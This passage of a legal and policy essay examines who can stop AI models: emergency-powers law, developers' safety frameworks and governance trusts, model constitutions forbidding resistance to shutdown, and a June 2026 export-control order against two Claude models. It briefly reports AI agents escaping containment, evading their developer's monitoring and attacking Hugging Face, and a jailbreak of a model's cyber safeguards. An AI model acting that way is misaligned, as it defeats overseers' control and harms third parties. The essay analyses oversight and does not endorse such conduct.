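- The state immediately notifies the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has suspended and why, and notifies them again when the suspension ends.

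Even in an emergency, no state may derogate from certain rights, including the right to life, freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and the bans on torture, slavery and retroactive criminal punishment. National constitutions often give weaker protection. Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 18* reports that 70% of them let the head of state suspend some or all rights, and only about a quarter list any rights that cannot be suspended.

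Experts who met in Siracusa, Sicily, in 1984 drew up principles for interpreting these conditions. The Siracusa Principles are not binding, but they are much more precise than the treaty. A threat to the life of the nation must affect the whole population and at least part of the territory. It must also endanger people's physical safety, the state's independence or territory, or the basic working of the institutions that protect rights. A measure is not strictly necessary if ordinary powers would be adequate, and the government's opinion on whether they would be is not conclusive. Each measure must address an actual, clear, present or imminent danger, and fear of a potential danger is not enough.

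By that standard, the break-in at Hugging Face fell far short of an emergency, although an AI-run attack on a national power grid might be one. Most shutdown orders would not need a derogation, because the Covenant protects individuals rather than companies and contains no right to property. Users could complain that an order restricted their freedom to seek and receive information, but states may limit that freedom by law without a derogation where necessary for national security or public order. The Siracusa Principles are therefore useful mainly as a model for a shutdown statute. Their rule against acting on potential danger supports reserving the possible-harm trigger for mild, reversible measures.

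Treaty law is less definite about when emergency powers must end. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, holds that derogations must be exceptional and temporary. But in *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), a case about Britain's detention of foreign terrorism suspects, the European Court of Human Rights noted that its case law under a similar European treaty had never required an emergency to be temporary. The length of the emergency could affect only whether the response was proportionate. The court did find the detentions disproportionate, but because Britain had singled out foreigners.

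### The National Emergencies Act

The United States has tested time limits on emergency powers for half a century. Its Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers, so most of them come from Congress. The Militia Acts of 1792 divided the decisions well. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* (2023), a president who wanted to call out the militia against an insurrection first needed a judge to certify that local law enforcement could not cope. The acts expired after two years. George Washington complied with these conditions when he put down the Whiskey Rebellion in 1794.

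Congress was less careful in the twentieth century. In 1973 a Senate committee found four national emergencies still in force, the oldest dating from 1933, which it regarded as a scandal. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the powers that rested on them and set rules for new ones. The president declares an emergency and names the statutory powers he intends to use. The act does not define an emergency. According to Goitein's *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, a declaration makes available powers in 137 provisions of law, including powers to take over communications facilities and freeze Americans' assets. A declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which requires only a published notice.

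Congress's main safeguard was the power to end an emergency by a vote of both houses, without the president's signature. It lost that power because of *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case in which the House of Representatives had used a similar veto to overturn a decision not to deport Jagdish Chadha. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress can reverse such an executive decision only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. Congress amended the act in 1985 to comply. A president can now veto a resolution that ends his own emergency, and Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override him.

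Congress fell well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto in 2019, after President Trump declared an emergency to fund a border wall that Congress had refused to pay for. The House voted 248 to 181 to override, 38 votes short, and a Senate vote of 53 to 36 fell seven short. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, but only because President Biden signed the resolution despite having opposed it. Ackerman would require the votes of up to 80% of the legislature to continue an emergency, whereas American law since *Chadha* has in effect required 67% to stop one.

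The Brennan Center counted 51 national emergencies in force on 5 November 2026 (EconoTimes, *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers*, 2026). The oldest, over Iran, dates from 1979. In September, the president renewed the emergency declared after the 2001 attacks for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, 2026). In March, a month after the Supreme Court held that emergency economic powers do not authorise tariffs, he renewed the trade-deficit emergency he had used as the basis for his tariffs.

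The yearly sunset has done little to slow this. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* records that a second emergency over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice was late. The government later renewed it as if it had never lapsed. Another emergency, over Russian uranium, expired in 2013, but the president had already declared a replacement that protected the same property.

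The total of 51 overstates the problem in one respect. More than 90% of modern declarations rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents mostly use for foreign sanctions, and few people think of those as emergency rule. Goitein counts only five other declarations before 2019, all following sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. Abuse has since become more common. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, points to the energy emergency of January 2025, declared on the claim that the country produced too little energy. The same administration then obstructed new wind power and contributed to the loss of at least 26.5 gigawatts of planned capacity. An official who wanted to shut down a disfavoured AI company could find a pretext just as easily.

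Reformers across the political spectrum now want to reverse the default, so that an emergency ends unless Congress votes to continue it. The Brennan Center, a liberal law institute, and Cato both support this change. Reason's *Senators Rand Paul and Ron Wyden Pitch New Limitations* describes a stricter version proposed by Paul, who blocked the AI shutdown bill in September, and Wyden, a Democrat. The conservative Heritage Foundation accepts a much longer limit but would repeal emergency powers in areas where Congress can act quickly enough. Heritage's Canaparo (2022) argued in his testimony to Congress, *Examining Potential Reforms of Emergency Powers*, that Congress should declare most emergencies.

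| Proposal | How long a declaration lasts without Congress | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Paul and Wyden's bill, as Reason reports | 72 hours | Congress may approve up to 90 days at a time |
| Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver, as EconoTimes reports | 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session | Congress must pass new legislation |
| Cato Institute | About 20 days | Congress must approve each further year |
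| Brennan Center | 30 days | Congress must approve the declaration and every renewal |
| Heritage Foundation | Up to two years | The emergency ends |

Heritage's own history supports the shorter limits, since Congress declared war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Even 72 hours would usually be long enough to shut down an AI system before Congress votes. Unlike Ackerman's proposal, none of these raises the majority required for later renewals, so a president whose party controls Congress could renew an emergency for years.

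### Dangers without an end date

Every model for limiting emergency power assumes that the emergency will end. Rossiter requires a return to earlier conditions, which makes sense after a war. But once developers know how to build an AI model that can break into well-defended networks, such models become cheaper to build and the ability spreads, so the danger will not end.

American presidents already treat several technological dangers as emergencies, and none of those emergencies has ended. Presidents declared one over malicious cyber activity in 2015, one over the security of information technology supply chains in 2019, and one over American investment in sensitive technologies abroad in 2023. The Brennan Center's list shows that the president renewed the first two in spring 2026. Annual renewal has turned all three into standing policy without a vote in Congress.

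Governments can use the powers they take against an epidemic for other purposes, even as it subsides. More than two years into the COVID-19 emergency, President Biden relied on the emergency to justify a plan to cancel up to $600 billion of student debt. The Supreme Court later blocked the plan. Abiri and Guidi argue in *The Pandemic Constitution* that courts around the world lacked precedents for lockdowns and ruled on them incoherently. Courts would have even fewer precedents for the withdrawal of an AI model.

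France's experience with terrorism shows that formally ending an emergency may not end its powers. The government declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and parliament extended it six times. The emergency expired in November 2017, just after a new law had made versions of several emergency powers permanent, including house searches and restrictions on suspects' movements. Parliament had at least debated and voted on the permanent powers, which Congress has not done for most of the American ones.

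A lasting danger also makes it hard to tell whether an order is still needed. An absence of attacks after a shutdown could mean that the shutdown worked or that the model was never dangerous. Ackerman expected that only repeated attacks could sustain an 80% majority, so his rule would end a necessary shutdown about as soon as an unnecessary one, and the model might come back as dangerous as before. Renewal by presidential notice would let either shutdown continue indefinitely. Legislators need evidence of the danger that does not depend on whether an attack has occurred since the shutdown, such as new tests of the model or a comparison with what rival models can now do.

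These difficulties are much smaller if emergency power covers only incidents. An escaped agent is an emergency that ends when its operator has shut down every copy and fixed the flaw that let it out. A capability that will exist from now on calls for ordinary legislation on testing or licensing. The Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive* similarly raises the possibility that Congress might do better to treat some older crisis laws as ordinary grants of power. An emergency order against a dangerous model would then need to last only until the legislature had time to decide on a permanent rule.

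## Leaving the decision to the developer

Most decisions to stop an AI system involve no emergency power because developers are stopping their own products. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release without waiting for any official to ask. A developer that hosts its own model can often see best what went wrong because it holds the records of what the model did. It can also act narrowly by suspending an account, switching off a feature or restoring the previous version. To get the same result, a government would have to learn what had happened, find a legal power that covered it and then tell the developer what to do.

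These advantages are useful only if the developer acts on them. In July 2026, OpenAI shut down the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack without needing anyone's permission. It could also have halted the ExploitGym run without permission after the alert of 27 June, but it did not.

### Who inside the company can stop a model

Three leading developers have published policies on dangerous models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said it was still the foundation of its approach. The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* came out in September 2025. All three mainly concern whether to go ahead with a model and contain much less about withdrawing one that people already use.

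| Developer | Finding that should hold a model back | Who decides | Who may overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The risks outweigh the benefits | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; in one type of case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve |
| OpenAI | The model has reached a set level of dangerous capability without sufficient safeguards | The company's leadership, advised by a group of staff | The board, through its Safety and Security Committee |
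| Google DeepMind | The model has reached a "critical capability level" without an adequate case for its safety | Internal governance bodies | Nobody outside Google |

Anthropic's staff write a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, then decide whether the company's plans are acceptable. The board and the Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is necessary only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger from other developers' models.

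The first version of the policy, in 2023, committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company replaced that commitment in February 2026. It now promises to delay models capable of automating AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises to delay them if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but nothing obliges it to.

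Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument has some force, because withdrawing a model prevents little harm when equivalents remain available. But every developer in a close race can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them stops. Anthropic accepts in its policy that third parties with authority over all frontier developers should ideally judge whether each developer's case for safety is good enough.

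OpenAI's framework sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the company must not release it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to such harm, so it also needs safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, makes recommendations that the leadership can reject. OpenAI did not name the group's members when it published the framework, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. In August 2026 the company dissolved the Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The same executives still make the decisions, but it is less clear who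 gathers the evidence for them.

Google DeepMind's policy is the least specific about who decides. An earlier version named several internal councils that might approve the response to a dangerous capability, and it allowed for pausing deployment or further development.

These policies assign decisions to executives, but during an incident the person on call may in effect make them. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, recommends that companies specify who can impose a pause, on what evidence, and what must change before work resumes. He would also require anyone who overrides a pause to record the reasons before release. On 27 June, such rules could have let the on-call staff halt the run on suspicion alone and required a senior colleague to justify restarting it.

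### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Executives who decide whether to stop their own products need someone to check them, and Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust partly for that purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five trustees whom the company has tried to insulate from any financial interest in its success. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the Trust was to fill one of five board seats at first and a majority later. By October 2026 it was entitled to fill four of seven seats.

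That month Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. The Trust holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. It has no vote on the other matters that go to stockholders generally. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic also states that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

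The Trust therefore cannot order anyone to withdraw a model. If the directors refused to stop a release that the trustees thought too dangerous, the trustees could replace them with people who would stop it. That might be quick enough to block a planned launch, but it would be little use against an escaped agent. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives the Trust a veto over going ahead with a model only when the Risk Report depends heavily on marginal risk, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that the Trust can stop company decisions. The Trust can also request an outside review of any Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

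The Trust's majority has also been weaker in practice than on paper. The pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, reported that one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant in early October, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties, so he would have decided whether to delay a model if the board had split evenly.

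Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warned that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust on terms the company had not published. Anthropic has since filed the trust agreement. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which he thinks looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Lichtenberg (2026) lists the Trust's four current members in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*: the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national-security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and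 a Harvard physicist.

Few outsiders could force the trustees to do their job. According to Sharma, outside shareholders can enforce the trust agreement in court only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and throughout the case. At the $1.5 trillion valuation reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, that stake would probably be worth around $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement, but their own conduct would be in question.

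### The OpenAI Foundation and the crisis of November 2023

OpenAI has a non-profit at the top instead of a trust. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. This arrangement dates from October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring if it met certain conditions. Those conditions let the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a release even when the company's own rules would permit it. They also require the company's directors to consider only its mission, not returns to stockholders, on questions of safety and security.

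On paper, this gives the committee more direct power over models than Anthropic's Trust has. *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* (Peters, 2024) reported that the committee could already delay launches. Its chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. When the Associated Press asked him in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, he declined to say, so the public cannot judge how it uses this power. The agreement's terms could also change. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that the Foundation retains its veto on safety, but that if OpenAI's structure hampered a sale of shares, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

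An earlier OpenAI board had even clearer legal authority but could not make its decision last. In 2023 the non-profit's board controlled the company outright, and investors had no vote. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave employees little further explanation. Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. The employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, was in doubt.

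Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who removed him were leaving the board. The four had the authority to dismiss him but could not run the company afterwards, because they could not prevent staff from leaving or Microsoft from recruiting them.

The crisis is an imperfect test of a safety decision. A law firm that later investigated for OpenAI concluded that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety. A delayed model is also easier for employees to accept than a new chief executive, and a board that showed them evidence of danger might keep their support. But any board that orders a costly stop will need the staff to carry it out, and many employees at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic own shares. If Mowshowitz is right about Anthropic's voting rules, its founders and employees could prevail by a vote, as OpenAI's staff did by threatening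 to resign.

### Restraint without an order

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model it could have sold, because it judged the model so much better at hacking than earlier ones that general release would be dangerous. Instead, it gave access to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. No government had ordered this, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it, since the policy has no capability threshold for cyberattacks.

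Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined the public evidence for Anthropic's judgement in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It concluded that the model was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but it was unclear whether the model was much better at finding them in practice. The restriction therefore had a sound basis, though a narrower one than the most alarming accounts implied. The seven-month lead also suggests how long the restriction could help before other developers caught up. Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use in June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

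The case is good evidence that a developer can give up sales without an order. It is weaker evidence that developers will do so when the loss would be severe, because Anthropic went on selling its other models and the publicity advertised its lead. Restricting the model also meant choosing who could start defending themselves first. A hospital or a foreign government outside the programme had no say in that choice and nobody to appeal to. Deciding who gets protection first is closer to a public function than a commercial one, and Anthropic's technical knowledge gave it no special claim to decide.

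### What developers tell their models about correction

A decision to stop a model is easier to carry out if the model does not resist. Developers try to train their models to accept correction, so they must specify whose correction the models should accept. Anthropic does this for its model Claude in what it calls a constitution, the current version of which it published in January 2026. Claude should give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight. It may object to an instruction or refuse to take part in something it thinks wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape in order to avoid retraining or shutdown. If instructions about oversight conflict, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say.

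Anthropic argues that it should have the final say over Claude because current laws and norms make it the responsible party, not because it has any special wisdom. It also argues that a model that chose a different overseer for itself would already be behaving dangerously. In Raz's terms, the claim rests less on competence than on the need for someone identifiable to be in charge. A change in the law could therefore give the final say to someone else.

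The constitution also covers cases in which the wrong people are in control. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, or that Anthropic's official processes are engaged in extreme misconduct, it should stop helping and become passive. Even then, it should not resist being shut down, whether by Anthropic or by a thief. This rule also allows wrongful shutdowns, but people can usually reverse them.

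OpenAI gives its models a similar order of authority. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), it made faithfulness to human intent the first of five values, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. An earlier edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, had ruled out self-preservation and evading shutdown as goals. Neither company gives regulators a direct way to correct its models, so a government must work through the developer.

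These documents describe what the companies are aiming for, and training may not achieve it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face crossed boundaries that OpenAI had intended them to stay within. Whoever has the authority to intervene should therefore not rely on a model's cooperation, and must be able to shut the model down without it.

### How strong the developer's claim is

The first argument for leaving the decision to developers is their competence. The developer has the logs and the controls, and its engineers know the system better than any official does. It can choose the narrowest measure that works, which helps it meet the proportionality test. But OpenAI had all these advantages in July and still took 12 days to discover that its agents had reached the internet. The argument is strongest when customers misuse a product or an update goes wrong, and weaker when the system can evade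 its developer's monitoring or when the harm falls on people whose losses the developer can't easily estimate.

Property rights supply a legal basis for leaving the decision to the developer. A developer owns its model and can normally withdraw it under its contracts with customers, so it may act without permission. But ownership gives no reason to make the developer's decision final if it refuses to stop the model. The owner of a factory may close it at any time, and a safety inspector may close it too if it endangers the neighbours.

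A company's published promises can also have some legal force. Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI publishes its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose. Its Preparedness Framework is a separate document, so a promise made only there may not be enforceable under the act. The fines are also small for companies of this size.

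The sums involved make the commercial objection hard to dismiss. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. Withdrawing all its models for 90 days would cost it about a quarter's revenue while many of its computing bills continued. Developers can reply that a catastrophe would cost them more than a pause, and that Anthropic, with $131 billion on hand, could afford one. That reply holds for harms that people would trace to the company and that it would have to pay for, but not for harms that fall mostly on outsiders or for a catastrophe too large for the company to pay the damages. Sharma proposes that a company's finance chief calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch, which would at least show whether the company could afford to use its own safeguards.

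Developers also lack a public mandate. One answer is that companies recall cars and medicines without one, and dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere. But Hugging Face could not have avoided the harm by changing supplier, because the attack had nothing to do with its being an OpenAI customer. Anthropic's trustees are supposed to consider the wider public, but they choose their own successors and the public cannot remove them. OpenAI's Foundation comes slightly closer to meeting the authorisation test, because its safety powers rest partly on an agreement with two elected attorneys general. However, their voters live in two American states, while the company has users all over the world.

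Accountability is weak for similar reasons. Anthropic commissions an outside review each year of whether it followed its policy's procedures, and the Trust writes a closing commentary for Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). Outsiders can learn more about what the company did from the review and the commentary, but neither the reviewers nor the readers can penalise it for a bad decision.

Leaving the decision to the developer does not help if the developer is the danger. Executives who meant to abuse a model could hide the project from most of their staff, and they could train a version that doesn't refuse or that is secretly loyal to them. This weakens the usual reply, which is that employees and a model trained to refuse abuse can both object. Anthropic's constitution does tell Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power, and the company's refusal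 to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans shows that a developer can be a check on others. But abusive executives would also control the logs that might expose them and the switch that could stop them. Someone outside the company would need access to its records, the authority to order a shutdown, and a way to enforce the order that did not depend on those executives.

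## Using powers a government already has: the June 2026 order against two Claude models

In June 2026 the US government had no statute written for shutting down an AI model, so it used an export control statute against two Claude models. A government can use an existing law immediately, without a new vote in Congress. But Congress set this law's conditions with other dangers in mind, so officials may have to interpret them broadly to cover an AI model.

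### From release to restoration

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

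Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required it to have a licence to give any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to either model. Anthropic faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, unless they were lawful permanent residents. It would last "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report.

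Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore disabled the models for everyone that evening, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

Talks followed almost every day. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, Fortune (2026) reported. On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer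 safeguards, came back first because Anthropic could limit it to users the government had vetted.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, although the dispute had been over one jailbreak. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

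### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the administration's account on X the day after the order. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's full hacking abilities. By his account, officials asked Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware quotes Sacks as saying the administration then acted "reluctantly". Rozenshtein quotes him as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

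Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later gave the same task to eight other models, including one of its own small models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight could produce the same demonstration, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and had seen Amazon's findings, also said the prompts supported defensive work.

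The accounts are partly compatible, since a company that thought the finding trivial might well refuse to withdraw a product over it. Officials also had some reason for alarm, because Anthropic itself had held back an earlier Mythos model in April over its hacking ability. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes some commentators who thought the company was now suffering the consequences of its own warnings.

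Much of the disagreement is about what should count as a dangerous model. Hoefer (2026) distinguishes two tests in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. A government can ask whether a model adds materially to what an adversary could already do with other tools, or it can act whenever a model has a sensitive capability, regardless of what else is available. Anthropic's comparison with other models is a strong defence under the first test but irrelevant under the second. Hoefer sees a serious argument for the second test, which is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. But that test, like a trigger based on possible harm, would let officials act against almost any developer.

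Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with the company. If the report was true, it would explain the form of the order much better than the jailbreak does, because the jailbreak would work just as well for American criminals, and the order left them free to use the model.

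When the government lifted the controls, it had not published Amazon's report, any technical assessment of its own, or the standard it had applied. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence. The public learned the contents of Lutnick's letters from journalists. Officials also did not explain what had satisfied them, although Anthropic had by then trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

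### Whether export law allowed the order

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, is part of the Export Administration Regulations, which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. It lets BIS tell a company privately that specific exports now need a licence. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and it takes effect without public consultation. Commerce has used such letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but never nearly so broadly.

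BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* sets a narrow trigger, an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in one of a short list of countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, or serve a "military-intelligence end use" there. That end use means work on military equipment and similar items in support of such an intelligence service. A criminal gang's use of Fable 5 to rob a bank would not meet this test. Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to military-intelligence users, Freifeld reports, but gave no facts to support it.

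He also applied the requirement to foreigners everywhere, although the regulation covers only the listed countries and their intelligence services. Commerce's best answer is probably that only a worldwide rule would stop a Chinese officer from opening an account by posing as a Canadian, but he could just as easily pose as an American. Under the regulation, BIS must also review licence applications with a presumption of denial, which made the licence requirement close to a ban.

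Lutnick's second provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies, including by individual letter, but only if the government has identified those technologies through an interagency process with a public comment period (text on FindLaw). Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, including Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the House shutdown bill, asked Lutnick whether he had complied with that requirement (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026).

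Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). He may be right about "is informed" letters in general, but a letter that relies on § 4817 also depends on an earlier finding about the technology itself. Commerce would have to show a court that somebody had made that finding.

Even if both provisions applied, there still had to be an export, and Fable 5 was a hosted model whose weights never went to its users. For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce relied on the deemed-export rule, which treats the "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person as an export to that person's home country. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled designs to an Iranian colleague, the law treats the designs as exported to Iran. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release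 as a foreign person's inspection of an item that reveals technology or source code, or a spoken or written exchange of either.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a model fits this definition, since a user never sees its weights, architecture or code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Commerce could reply that a rival can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation, so that access eventually gives away the technology. The essay answers by analogy to object code, the form of a program that computers run, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

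Rozenshtein was more favourable. The day before Bloomberg published the letter, he called the legal framework "facially plausible". He separately considered three things an order might control.

| What the order controls | Who loses access | Rozenshtein's view of the legal fit |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anthropic's foreign staff who work with them | Good, because the weights are the technology itself |
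| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who ask for them | Arguable, because an answer may be information needed to develop or use a controlled item |
| All use of the model | Every foreign user | Doubtful, because export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of software |

The two analyses agree more than their conclusions suggest. Harvard Law Review accepts that access to the weights is probably a release, and Rozenshtein thinks it "far from clear" that remote use is an export. He notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The analyses differ mainly over dangerous answers. On that point the letter's wording supports the essay, because Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers might help someone build.

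Most of the order's practical effect therefore depended on its weakest legal theory. The strongest theory would have justified removing only foreign staff who handled the weights, and Anthropic might have needed some of them to fix the jailbreak.

### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. It had built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the judge to set the order aside. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company argued in its complaint that the government had exceeded its statutory powers and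 that Legion's contract gave it a right to use Fable 5.

Legion dropped the case after access returned, and the court never ruled on whether using a model is an export. One of Legion's lawyers said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat. Anthropic had more at stake but was not a party. It was evidently willing to litigate, since it was already suing the government over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. But it needed Commerce's agreement to get its models back quickly, and a lawsuit might have delayed that. If officials can settle each dispute within weeks, courts may never define the limits of this power.

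### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI ten days before Lutnick's letter. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in May. Much of the order concerns defending government networks and finding software flaws. Its third section gave officials 60 days to create a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

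Officials also had to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and could consult officials about who those partners should be. The order did not create a power to block a release. It states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models.

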